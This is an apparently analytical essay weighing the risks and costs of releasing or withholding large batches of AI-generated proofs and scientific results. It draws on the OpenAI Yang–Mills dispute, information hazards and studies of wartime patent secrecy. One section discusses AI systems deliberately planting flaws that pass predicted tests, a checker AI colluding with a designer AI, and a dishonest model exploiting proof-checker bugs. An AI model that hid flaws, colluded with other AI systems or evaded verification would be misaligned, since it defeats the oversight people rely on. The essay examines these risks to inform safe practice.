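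The accusation is accurate but incomplete. OpenAI cited AGMAI's advice and kept testing its internal models. But AGMAI had also advised companies on how to publish if they went ahead, and it had not called for a boycott. AHM also denied that the release advances mathematics. That position is harder to defend if progress includes true theorems that other people can use, and Leech and colleagues report that the zeta function paper had already led to further work by others. But AHM judges progress by human understanding, and people understood very little of the released mathematics on October 7.

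Chu argues more fully that a large supply of machine proofs might leave people understanding less, for three reasons. People understand mathematics better when they produce it themselves, so they lose some of that understanding when a machine does the proving. Many people become mathematicians because they hope to add something new, and they may not stay if their job is to read existing solutions. And the remaining work, mostly checking and explaining, may be less enjoyable than the work it replaces. Chu also worries that mathematicians will keep promising ideas to themselves because someone with a powerful model could finish them first.

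The first part of this is persuasive and fits what Tao said about learning from failed attempts. The second part is a prediction about what people will do, and Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, predicts nearly the opposite. In an essay written after First Proof's opening round, when AI models could prove only fairly minor theorems, he imagined a library, generated by superintelligent AI, that holds every possible proof, so that nobody who walked in could prove anything new. Litt thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and would get straight to work. "My job wouldn't even change at all," he told Scientific American. In his view, mathematicians' job is to understand things, and nearly everything in the library would be new to them.

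Litt and Chu disagree about whether enough people will keep studying proofs they had no chance of finding. Volunteers began rewriting OpenAI's papers within three weeks, which lends Litt's view some support. But a few enthusiasts in the first month are weak evidence of who will want to enter the profession in ten years, and Chu is as concerned about newcomers as about established mathematicians like Litt.

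Every book in Litt's library is correct, which makes it much better than OpenAI's repository. In First Proof's opening round, the models solved perhaps eight of the ten problems but also produced, as Litt put it, "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". He warned that mathematical institutions were not adapting to what was coming. The mathematicians who visit his library are also presumably paid, and their enthusiasm for it won't help much if universities stop paying people to understand proofs because machines can supply them.

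Chu says the strongest argument against banning AI proofs is that a ban would itself hold back understanding, since people would go without answers they could have studied. Chu also concedes that mathematics would advance more slowly without AI and that a worldwide ban is unlikely to work. The essay's case then rests on the moral claim that AI companies are engaged in a dangerous project, and that each important theorem their models prove makes them richer and more influential. Someone who doesn't share this view of the companies could accept nearly everything Chu says about understanding and still prefer AGMAI's answer, which is to publish the proofs and pay people to study them.

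Chu advises against producing such proofs, but even a company that agrees would get little guidance on what to do with 372 of them already on its servers. Deleting them would not restore anyone's belief that the problems were beyond AI.

### The Yang–Mills proof

Later in October, OpenAI announced three more major results and handled each one differently. *OpenAI announces three major scientific breakthroughs* (Yang, 2026), a report in Chinese, describes all three.

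OpenAI obtained a proof of the local smoothing conjecture on October 18 and had a Lean version the next day. The conjecture is, roughly, that waves can be extremely concentrated only for a short time. OpenAI asked outside experts how it might organise a collaboration around the proof. They advised the company to publish directly, as it had on October 6, and it did.

The second result disproves the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about the minimum time any computer needs to solve certain logic problems. Hundreds of papers depend on the hypothesis. OpenAI made the proof public and invited three specialists to lead the work of verifying and explaining it. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had helped propose the hypothesis.

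OpenAI did not publish the third proof. It shows that a version of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between elementary particles, exists as a precise mathematical object. This is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five scientists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, and the committee kept the proof private while checking it.

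AGMAI objected at once and requested immediate release. The passage of its request that the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on October 27 doesn't name the result. It probably refers to this one, because the other two proofs were already public and the committee later acknowledged a controversy over its decision to withhold this one. AGMAI wrote that understanding should develop in the open, with the same access for everyone. OpenAI had said it delayed the release because the Lean version was unfinished. Since the company now said that version was complete, AGMAI saw "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further".

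The committee thought there was one. On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean file matched the ones physicists and mathematicians use. They hoped to release the proof the following week. In a later statement, they reported that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on.

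These are real faults, and AGMAI was wrong if it thought a finished Lean proof left nothing important to check. But that doesn't mean the committee had to do the checking in private. Other physicists could have noticed the same weakness in a public file, perhaps sooner, and people whose work had gone uncredited would have had a strong reason to look. The private check did allow the first readers to get the proof together with an account of its limits. The committee compared this to the way preprint servers already hold new papers for a few days while moderators look at them.

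It therefore argued for a short hold of fixed length, but conceded that the group applying such a policy should not set it. Physicists needed to discuss the policy openly, and they had not yet done so. By November 25 the committee had reported on OpenAI's first submission. That day OpenAI released all the remaining material, marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems. It also promised to release any later material without delay until physicists had held that discussion. AGMAI got the policy it wanted about four weeks after asking for it.

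The label "unassessed" may be the most useful thing to come out of the dispute. It lets readers start studying results at once, knowing not to rely on them yet. It only works for results that are safe to show everybody.

### Announcing results without showing them

OpenAI's two announcements of unpublished work had some value. After the September announcement, AGMAI could hold its survey and publish recommendations before the papers came out. After the October one, it could press for the release of a proof it would not otherwise have known about. A company that withholds results without announcing them faces no such pressure.

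But outsiders can't test an announcement if the results behind it are unpublished. OpenAI had earlier given a success rate of 45 per cent, according to Leech and colleagues, while the rate in the October release was about 9 per cent. The two figures may well describe different sets of problems, but mathematicians had no way to find out what the first one meant until October. A company that wants to impress investors or rivals has good reason to publish the larger number early.

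The September announcement also affected people working on problems the model had never worked on. OpenAI said only that the results came from most areas of mathematics, so a doctoral student two years into a difficult problem could not tell whether the model had already solved it, and had to decide whether to continue, switch problems or wait. If Chu is right that people lose interest in solved problems, such an announcement is worse than either publishing the solutions or saying nothing, because it makes a problem less attractive without teaching anyone the solution.

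With Yang–Mills, people at least knew which problem OpenAI meant. But they heard about a major theorem about a month before the committee published its account of what was wrong with the formal statement and the credits. If the proof had failed the stronger tests, the correction would have come after a month of headlines.

OpenAI avoided all this with the local smoothing conjecture. It kept quiet for about a week while it formalised the proof and took advice, then announced the result and published the proof together. For a theorem with no evident dangers, this approach is better than either of the other two. A company that can't publish so soon could still name the problems and promise a date without revealing any proofs, which would have spared the student most of the uncertainty. But if a result exposed a weakness in a widely used cipher, attackers could learn from the same list where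 to look.

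## What harm can come from releasing results that nobody understands?

A published result can hurt people through malice or ignorance. Someone may deliberately use a correct result to attack others, as a thief would use a flaw in a bank's software. Or someone with good intentions may apply a result blindly, without knowing why it works or where it stops working. Secrecy can stop the thief, but it helps much less when a hospital gives patients a drug nobody understands, because the doctors need to know more about the drug.

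### True information that helps an attacker

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The definition excludes false claims, so if people die because a company wrongly announced that a drug was safe, the cause is an ordinary error rather than an information hazard. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious these hazards are. His paper offers useful distinctions to someone deciding whether to release a result, but no evidence that any particular result should stay secret.

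A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a well-prepared person needs. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something already public. Someone who wants to do harm must work out which of countless options is the most promising, so a hint saves them a long search. A company that withholds a file but announces what is in it deals only with the data hazard.

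A dangerous result is harder to find in a large batch at first, because an attacker has as much to read as everyone else. But if a reviewer sorts the results by danger and the list leaks, an attacker can go straight to the most dangerous ones. Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the secret is valuable. For example, a company that published a numbered series of papers with one number missing would invite people to guess what the missing paper contained.

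Results can cause harm before anyone decides whether to publish them, because they can be stolen. Bostrom gives the example of military research, where a country invents a weapon, its enemy steals or copies the design, and the country faces its own invention in the next war. Similarly, a company that runs a model on thousands of problems in a sensitive field has produced results worth stealing, even if it never publishes them.

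### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Publishing a result can help defenders as well as attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes what determines which side gains more.

Attackers gain little from a publication if they could have found the same thing themselves, or if they cannot use it. Those who gain most are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone. It includes more skilled attackers if only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, and less skilled ones if the publication includes something ready to use, such as a program that carries out the attack.

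An AI model could widen the zone in both directions. It may find something that no person would have found for decades, and deliver it as working code. A chatbot can explain a difficult paper to someone who could never have read it alone. But if nobody can yet think of a harmful use for a theorem, nobody is in the zone, which is one reason OpenAI's October release looked fairly safe.

Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new, a good defence exists, and they can get that defence to everyone who needs it. The fields that Shevlane and Dafoe compare differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

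| What someone publishes | What defenders can do | Who probably gains more |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | Write a patch, often within weeks, and send it out over the internet | Defenders, if the software's maker hears first |
| Research that helps people make a virus | Develop a vaccine or treatment, if one is possible | Attackers, if no vaccine or treatment is within reach |
| A weakness in locks that share a master key | Replace the locks by hand, one building at a time | Attackers, until the owners replace them |
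| Research on enriching uranium, in the 1960s | Very little, since a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a bunker | Attackers |

Locksmiths accused the researcher who published the weakness in the locks in 2003 of being irresponsible. He came from computer security, where people expect to disclose flaws. He acknowledged that no simple defence was completely effective unless the owner gave up master keys altogether.

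Shevlane and Dafoe noticed AI researchers borrowing the same expectation from computer security. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Some critics of the delay argued, as a security researcher might, that attackers could easily build a similar model and that defenders needed to study GPT-2 itself. But many uses of AI exploit the way people behave. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice by phone, and no software update can stop employees from trusting a voice they recognise.

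The two researchers tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They argued from examples and did not measure any misuse. They considered only security, leaving out other benefits of publication such as economic growth and scientific progress. The holder of a result can use their framework to decide which questions to ask about it, but a result that favours attackers may still be worth publishing for its other uses.

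Attackers probably have an extra advantage when nobody understands the result. They can use a method of attack without knowing why it works, but defenders usually need to know why in order to fix the weakness. Defenders can sometimes avoid this problem by replacing the whole system, as a bank might replace a broken cipher, or by having an AI system write a patch and then testing it. If they can do neither, publishing the result lets attackers use it while defenders are still trying to understand it.

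### One dangerous result among many

A larger batch of results is more likely to contain something very dangerous. Suppose that one result in 1,000 could cause a disaster in the wrong hands, and that whether one result is dangerous doesn't depend on the others. The chance that a batch of *n* results contains at least one dangerous result is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Results in the batch | Chance of at least one dangerous result |
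|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 per cent |
| 100 | 10 per cent |
| 372 | 31 per cent |
| 1,000 | 63 per cent |
| 3,000 | 95 per cent |

The one-in-1,000 figure is invented. It is surely much too high for pure mathematics. If the true rate there were one in 100,000, a batch of 372 results would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of containing a dangerous one. A rate of one in 1,000 would be far too low for a batch of software flaws.

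The total risk of a large batch of results is a weaker reason to withhold it than it seems. A company that published 1,000 results would create the same total risk as 1,000 scientists who each published one, and few people would want all those scientists to stop. The benefits also grow with the size of the batch. But each scientist would have spent months on the work and might have noticed the danger, whereas the company may not have read most of its results.

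The possible harms are also very unequal. Suppose that one result in a batch of 1,000 is dangerous. Each harmless result is worth $1 million to the public, and releasing the dangerous one does $10 billion of damage. Publishing everything loses the public about $9 billion. If the holder can find and withhold the dangerous result, publishing the other 999 gains nearly $1 billion. Even the fairly good screen described earlier, which misses one dangerous result in ten, would leave the public slightly worse off on average than publishing nothing. So the holder has a strong reason to pay for a careful search but little reason to withhold everything indefinitely.

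Dangerous results are likely to come in clusters, because a company may run its model on a whole family of related problems. For a given average rate, clustering makes it more likely that a batch contains no dangerous results, but a batch that contains one may contain several. Clustering also makes them easier to find, because reviewers can start with the subjects where they would expect trouble.

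### Using an answer without knowing why it works

Blind application is possible because people can use an answer before they can explain it. In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center compared this to taking out a loan. People get the benefit immediately and tell themselves that they will find the explanation later. Sometimes they find it quickly, and sometimes they never do.

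The phrase "intellectual debt" comes from "technical debt", which engineers run up when they make quick changes that complicate a system. In a later version of the essay, Zittrain gives the example of Boeing's 737 Max, an old design fitted with more powerful engines. The engines tended to push the aircraft's nose up, so Boeing added software to push it down again. But the software could act on false information from a sensor, and after two crashes the fleet was grounded worldwide. An engineer who inherits technical debt can at least hope to work out what earlier engineers did, but nobody ever had an explanation for the results that create intellectual debt.

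An answer that has always worked may fail in untested conditions. Google had software that was extremely good at recognising objects in photographs, but its builders could not say how it recognised any particular image. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat, and the software identified it as guacamole with complete confidence. Zittrain points out that software with a recognisable theory of whiskers and ears would be harder to fool. An attacker can also deliberately search for the conditions in which an unexplained system fails.

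Formal theorems are safer in this respect because they state the conditions under which they hold. An engineer who applies a theorem to a bridge must still judge whether the bridge meets those conditions. A new alloy or drug comes with a record of the tests it has passed, but not a complete list of the conditions under which it works.

Other researchers may also build on a result that is wrong. Öz warned in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (2026) that an AI system could convince scientists of a biological effect that isn't real. One known cause of exaggerated results is data leakage, in which a model's test data influences its training. The model then looks more accurate than it is, and other laboratories struggle to repeat its success, according to Data & Society's *Response to the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP) Request for Information*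 (2025).

Small error rates add up in a chain of research. If ten results each depend on the one before, and each step has a 2 per cent chance of introducing an error, the chance of at least one error is 18 per cent. A researcher who understood the early steps might notice that a later one looked odd, but one who knows only that each step passed its test is less likely to. Scientists who defer to AI systems can also overestimate their own understanding, according to an argument by Lisa Messeri and MJ Crockett cited by Data & Society, a research institute.

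Some harm appears only after people have come to depend on a result. Zittrain fears that companies will put machine-learning models into larger systems and forget about them, as builders once did with asbestos. As the data behind a model goes out of date, its answers get worse. By then, the people who used to make those judgements may have moved to other jobs, leaving nobody to notice the decline.

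Results that seem safe separately can also cause trouble together. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found an ordinary genetics book listed on Amazon for about $1.7 million. Each day, one seller set its price at 1.27059 times a rival's, while the rival set its price at 0.9983 times the first seller's. Each rule made sense by itself, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.268 (1.27059 × 0.9983) each day, enough to take a $40 book past $1.7 million in 45 days.

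Nobody had to buy the book, but financial markets can do more damage in the same way. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped more than $1 trillion from the main US share indices for 36 minutes. Neither case is purely one of people using something they didn't understand. The booksellers presumably understood their own pricing rules but failed to foresee how those rules would interact. Predicting how two systems would interact would be even harder if nobody understood either of them.

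Testing every combination of drugs soon becomes impossible. A hundred new drugs make 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, so if doctors wanted to be free to combine them, they would need much more than 100 times the testing of a single drug. Zittrain writes that in practice people discover harmful interactions when patients start to suffer from them.

### What a trial can show without a theory

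People have always used things they couldn't explain, often rightly. Aspirin dates from 1897, but according to Zittrain, nobody could explain how it worked until 1995. The official information for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, describes its mechanism as unknown. Zittrain agrees that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody can explain how it works.

Tao raised the question again in an October 2026 talk. He asked how comfortable people would be with an AI-produced cancer treatment that had a formal certificate of correctness and had passed a phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval, if no human understood how it was found. His critics answered that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course welcome it, as Hullman (2026) reports in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*.

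The critics are right about that patient, who may die without treatment and can reasonably accept a large unknown risk. A healthy person offered the same drug to prevent cancer might reasonably refuse. Philosophers still disagree about whether people can claim to know something because an opaque AI system produced it. *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, 2026) surveys this debate, which a regulator does not have to settle before approving a drug.

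A drug trial doesn't need a theory of how the drug works, because it measures what happens to people. If doctors give a drug to a random half of several thousand patients, and that half live clearly longer, the drug almost certainly helped. Later patients can expect the same benefit if they resemble the people in the trial and take the drug in the same way. They can also be fairly confident that the drug is safe, as long as any serious side effect is common enough and quick enough to have appeared in the trial.

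Drug trials can easily miss rare side effects. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them will have a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. For a side effect that affects one in 10,000, the chance is only 26 per cent, and doctors might dismiss a single case as a coincidence. If ten million people later took the drug, about 1,000 of them would suffer that side effect. An explanation of how the drug works would help by suggesting which rare harms doctors should watch for and which other drugs patients should avoid.

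The comparison with medicine fails when nobody runs a trial. A new drug normally needs a regulator's approval, but a trader can start using a new pricing rule immediately. Some things, such as a microbe that could spread around the world, can't have a proper trial because they affect everyone at once and leave no untreated group for comparison.

The best way to prevent people from applying a result that nobody understands is often to restrict its use. A regulator can refuse to license a drug even if its formula is public. Publication may help, because more people can then look for the explanation. Restricting use is a weaker safeguard for anything that people can download and use at home.

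Shevlane and Dafoe point out that when unintended harm comes from a defect in a technology, someone can often fix the technology itself, and its makers might delay publication until they have. Zittrain wants society to keep a "balance sheet" of intellectual debt, a record of where people rely on answers they can't explain, so that researchers know which explanations to look for first. He also suggests that companies deposit otherwise hidden data sets and algorithms with academics once the public depends on them. Both ideas would suit a large batch of results, since the holder could mark each one as unexplained and list its known uses.

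### Flaws that an AI system plants on purpose

Testing catches accidental flaws well because the thing being tested doesn't change its behavior for the test. A drug, for example, doesn't act differently because it is in a trial. But an AI system with harmful goals might produce a design that passes every test the system predicts people will run, then behaves differently later.

In *AGI Ruin*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) imagined an extreme case. An AI system designs microscopic machines and hides in the design the code for a new superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. A second AI system, which people have asked to check the design, finds the code but lets the design through because the new superintelligence would share power between the two systems. Using a checker from another company would not help, because the two systems cooperate deliberately.

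Yudkowsky's example depends on machines far beyond what people can build today. A simpler version needs only a program with a backdoor, which human programmers can already write. The AI system doesn't need to have bad aims either, since an employee or an intruder could tamper with the model or the files.

In a large batch of results, planted flaws are worse than accidental ones. If errors are independent, the holder learns little about the other results from finding one. But a flaw that looks deliberate casts doubt on every result from the same model, including those that have passed all their tests. The holder would then have to repeat much of the checking with methods that a dishonest model could not have predicted.

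Publishing such a design lets more people look for the flaw, but it also lets more people build what the design describes. Outsiders would be a real help with a program, which they can inspect without running it, but less help with an organism or machine whose behaviour nobody can work out from the plans.

### Can people check a decisive result?

Yudkowsky also claimed, more broadly, that people could not check beforehand whether an AI output was safe if it would make a "pivotal act" possible. He uses that term for a step so decisive that it would stop anyone from destroying the world with AI.

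He argues that such a plan would be valuable because it would rely on facts about the world that people did not know, so they could not work out everything it would do. If they could, the AI system would be no better than they were in that field, and they would not need its plan. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they have never heard of.

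Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks checking is usually much easier than this. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an online post by a critic, quotes his summary that "verification is easier than generation". For example, testing a computer chip is easier than designing one, and a physicist who could never have invented general relativity can check its predictions.

The air conditioner example partly supports Christiano. People in the thirteenth century could have confirmed within a minute that it cooled the room. But they could not have known whether the gas inside would damage the atmosphere, as some refrigerants did in the twentieth century after decades of use. It is often easy to check that an invention does what its maker promised, but much harder to rule out side effects.

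The same post similarly objects that Christiano's intuition comes from a special class of problems, known as NP, for which people can check a proposed answer quickly. A sudoku puzzle, for example, may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute. Security is often different. One working attack proves that a program is unsafe, but proving it safe requires ruling out every possible attack.

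The everyday examples also involve authors who were trying to get things right, and even honest mistakes can go unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the error. If a clever author hid a mistake on purpose, it could presumably go undetected for longer.

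The history of the same theorem is somewhat encouraging. A computer helped prove it in 1976 by working through more cases than anyone could check by hand, which made many mathematicians uneasy. Separate teams later established that the result was correct without inspecting every case themselves. Data & Society describes how they rewrote the programs and ran them on different machines until people trusted the result.

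A valid formal proof of the right statement is just as good if a dishonest AI system wrote it. But such a system would have a motive to exploit bugs in Lean, the proof-checking software, so independent checkers matter even more in that case. Formal proofs can also show that a program meets a written specification, but people must then write down everything the program should never do, which can be as hard as writing the program.

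A proof about a physical design covers only the physics that somebody has put into it. If medieval engineers had proved an air conditioner safe, they would have proved it safe only according to medieval physics. Yudkowsky's argument is most convincing for physical designs, especially those that act on the human body or the natural world, and least convincing for mathematics, where people can already confirm theorems they could neither have proved nor understood. He is probably wrong that there can be no exceptions, since a decisive result might consist largely of software with a specification that people can understand. But nobody has shown that the most useful results will be like this.

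His claim concerns only outputs powerful enough to decide the world's future, and very few results in any batch are close to that powerful. For the rest, a holder can often ask for something easier to check. For example, it might ask the model for a tool that predicts how materials behave, test those predictions one at a time, and have people use the tool to make their own designs. This would be slower and might miss the best designs, but the model would have fewer opportunities to introduce a flaw that people don't notice.

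A holder who can neither check a design nor trust the model that produced it should not build it. Publishing such a design would let whoever is least cautious decide whether to build it.

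## What is lost while results are held back?

Withholding a dangerous result may prevent a disaster, but most results in a batch are probably harmless, and keeping those back has costs. There are five main ones:

1. People get the benefits later.
2. Other researchers don't start the work that would have built on the result.
3. People spend time on problems that somebody has already solved.
4. Errors survive that outside readers would have caught.
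5. Those who know the secret gain an advantage over everyone else.

Economists have measured the lost follow-up work and the duplicated effort fairly well. For the rest, a holder has to make its own estimate.

### Benefits that come later

Suppose an AI system designs a treatment that would save 10,000 lives a year. If its owner withholds the design for six months, and that delays every later step by six months, about 5,000 people die who would have lived. Those deaths may come years after the owner's decision, in the six months before the treatment reaches patients, so they are easy to overlook.

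The figure of 5,000 assumes that the treatment works. If it has a one in ten chance of working, the average loss is 500 lives. For a batch of twenty such candidates, the average loss is 10,000 lives.

A laboratory that withholds a result can estimate this kind of loss by multiplying the chance that the result works, the benefit per month once people use it, and the number of months withholding delays its use. That delay may be much shorter than the time the result is withheld. If the laboratory withholds a treatment for six months but spends that time running tests that were needed anyway, patients may lose nothing. If another laboratory finds the same treatment after two months and publishes it, patients lose about two months of benefit instead of six.

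The chance that a treatment doesn't work reduces the expected harm from delaying it, but delay is better than release only if people would use the treatment untested. Suppose doctors would start prescribing it on the day of publication. If it doesn't work, 2,000 patients a year will die because they gave up older treatments that do, and nobody will notice for five years. Holding the result back for a conclusive six-month test would prevent those 10,000 deaths.

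| Chance that the treatment works | Average lives lost by waiting six months to test it | Average lives lost by using it at once |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 4,500 | 1,000 |
| 67 per cent | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 50 per cent | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 10 per cent | 500 | 9,000 |

On these invented figures, doctors should wait for the test unless the treatment has at least a two in three chance of working. But a regulator can make them wait even if the design is public, so this is a reason to delay using the treatment and hardly a reason to withhold the design.

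### Follow-up work that never starts

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in every 25. The applications covered radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and other subjects. Inventors had no right of appeal and risked prison if they disobeyed. In November 1945 the government lifted nearly all the orders at once.

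Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that sudden end to secrecy to measure what had been lost. Inventions from 1940 had typically been secret for years, but those from 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret inventions with others from the same year and technical field, and checked whether later patents ever cited them. Among inventors who were not working on the government's wartime research contracts, secret inventions from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than those from 1940. The difference came from patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and it faded after that. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-up inventions was lost, but that the ideas were not forgotten for good.

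Products also arrived late. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms that had first appeared in patent titles. Almost none of the terms from secret patents were in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 they were as common as terms from other patents. Small firms that received many secrecy orders were also less likely to patent in the same field afterwards, until at least 1960.

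Gross found no such loss of citations for the government's research contractors. They had a customer for their secret inventions. They could also ask permission to show an invention to a supplier, which may have kept some of the work going.

The study has important limits. The orders withheld patent rights as well as information, so some firms may have given up because they could not expect a profit. The patent office printed citations only from 1947, so any earlier follow-up work is missing from the citation record. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so the damage to invention as a whole may have been small. The orders also seem to have kept the inventions secret. New technical words from secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in books until 1945, when their use jumped.

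A much milder restriction also had a lasting effect. In 2001 the company Celera published a draft of the human genome while a public project was still working on its own version. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research, but companies had to negotiate a licence to sell products based on it. These terms ended for each gene once the public project had sequenced it too, by 2003 at the latest.

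Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, traced what happened to 1,682 of these genes. By 2009, 3 per cent of them were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the other genes sequenced in 2001. Part of that gap probably existed from the start, because the public project had started with genes that doctors already cared about. Williams therefore followed the same genes before and after they became free, and compared Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. The restrictions seem to have reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

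The comparison between 2002 and 2003 is the most useful for a company considering a short delay. Once the later group became free, scientists published about as many papers a year on it as on the earlier group. But through 2009, they still knew less about what the later group did. The data fit a simple account in which one more year of restriction means losing a year of research that scientists never catch up on.

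Some of the lost work may have moved to other genes, in which case science as a whole lost less than 20 to 30 per cent. Celera's entry may also have sped up the public project, and the company might never have entered without the hope of selling data. The result doesn't extend to every kind of restriction. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or investment. Celera's contracts may have done more harm than patents because people didn't know what the contracts allowed. One scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

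The third study is about scientists who lost access to a large part of the world's research. From 1914, the First World War cut off scientists in Britain, France and later the United States from those in Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, checked the date stamps on journals in Harvard's library and found that a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 days in 1917.

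Iaria and colleagues compared scientists whose fields had relied on the best research from the enemy side, such as American biochemists, with those whose fields had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on enemy research also produced less work that earned a Nobel Prize nomination, and fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

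War disrupts science in many ways, so Iaria and colleagues tested other explanations. The result held when they left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons, and the scientists who had relied on foreign research had not died in greater numbers. Political hostility doesn't seem to explain it either, because scientists went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers about as much as before, and the only ones they stopped citing were recent. But these scientists lost letters, visits and conferences as well as journals, so missing papers account for only part of the 30 per cent.

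### Effort spent on solved problems

While a company withholds a solution, other people keep looking for it. If two teams had been working on each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, a six-month hold would have meant 372 team-years of work on problems that already had a full or partial answer.

A change in American patent law shows how much of this loss earlier publication can prevent. Until 2000, the US patent office published an application only when it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. It now publishes most applications after 18 months. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the change, arguing that it would harm inventors and reduce the flow of new inventions.

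*Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) counted how often examiners objected to a patent application because an earlier patent already covered the idea. Earlier publication reduced these objections by between 2.9 and 14.3 per cent, depending on the method. The effect is modest, but the study could only count duplication that reached a patent application, so it would miss a team that discovered halfway through its research that it was too late.

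The laureates' fears seem to have been mistaken. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared 316,563 American applications with European applications for the same inventions. The law did not affect the European applications. After the change, later patents cited the American versions 14.7 per cent more often, and the first citations came sooner. Firms whose patents were published about 16 months earlier than other firms' also increased their research spending by 4 per cent.

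The European office already published its versions after 18 months, so American inventors could have read about these inventions before the law changed. Many evidently did not, since publication in a familiar place still made a difference. A company that puts its results in an obscure repository may lose some of the benefit of releasing them.

Duplicated work can still be useful. A second team may find a shorter proof or a cheaper way to make a drug, and researchers learn from the attempt, as Tao pointed out. People for whom coming second counts as failure, such as doctoral students who need an original result, have the most to lose.

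### Errors that outside readers would have caught

Publication quickly exposed the wrong sign in OpenAI's October papers, and more cases like it are likely, because a large group of readers can be more likely to find an error than a few careful reviewers. If each of five careful reviewers has a 20 per cent chance of noticing an error, the chance that at least one does is 67 per cent. If the holder publishes and 100 people read the paper less carefully, each with a 5 per cent chance of noticing the error, the chance that at least one does is 99.4 per cent.

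That calculation overstates the benefit of publication in two ways. It assumes that readers' chances of finding an error are independent, but people with the same training tend to miss the same things. It also assumes that there are 100 readers. A proof of a famous conjecture will get that many, but a minor result in a batch of hundreds may get none, and then its errors will be no more likely to be found than if it had been withheld.

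An error in a secret result can also do damage inside the company, whose staff and AI systems may build on the result for months before an outsider can object. The company can reduce this risk by showing the result to specialists who promise to keep it private, but it has to guess which specialists would spot the problem. A public release also reaches people nobody would have thought to ask.

### What the holder gains by knowing first

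Secrecy doesn't hold everyone back equally. The government could use the inventions it had ordered American firms to hide. Gross found that large firms suffered less than small ones, and suggested that established firms may even gain from a secrecy policy because their rivals also lose access to new ideas.

Drug companies paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for its data, although they knew the public project would release the same sequences for free within two years. Craig Venter, who led Celera, explained that they "didn't want to wait for it."

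An AI company that withholds a result can sell early access to it. While nobody else knows the result, the company can also ask its model the questions that the result raises, then publish or patent all the answers. If it does this with each new batch of results, a rival may never catch up. Such a lead can also serve the public, as when a software maker learns of a flaw before criminals do. But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company is withholding results out of caution or to keep its lead, because it behaves the same way in both cases.

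### How far the studies apply to a batch of AI results

The inventions, genes and journals in these studies contained knowledge that was mostly sound and that people knew how to use. A batch of unread AI results may not be mostly sound, and people may not know how to use it.

The easier difference to allow for is that some of the results may be wrong. If a tenth of them are, the public loses roughly a tenth less from withholding the batch, and slightly less again because nobody wastes time on the false ones. This adjustment is small for a batch with a low error rate but large for a batch of untested drug candidates, most of which will fail.

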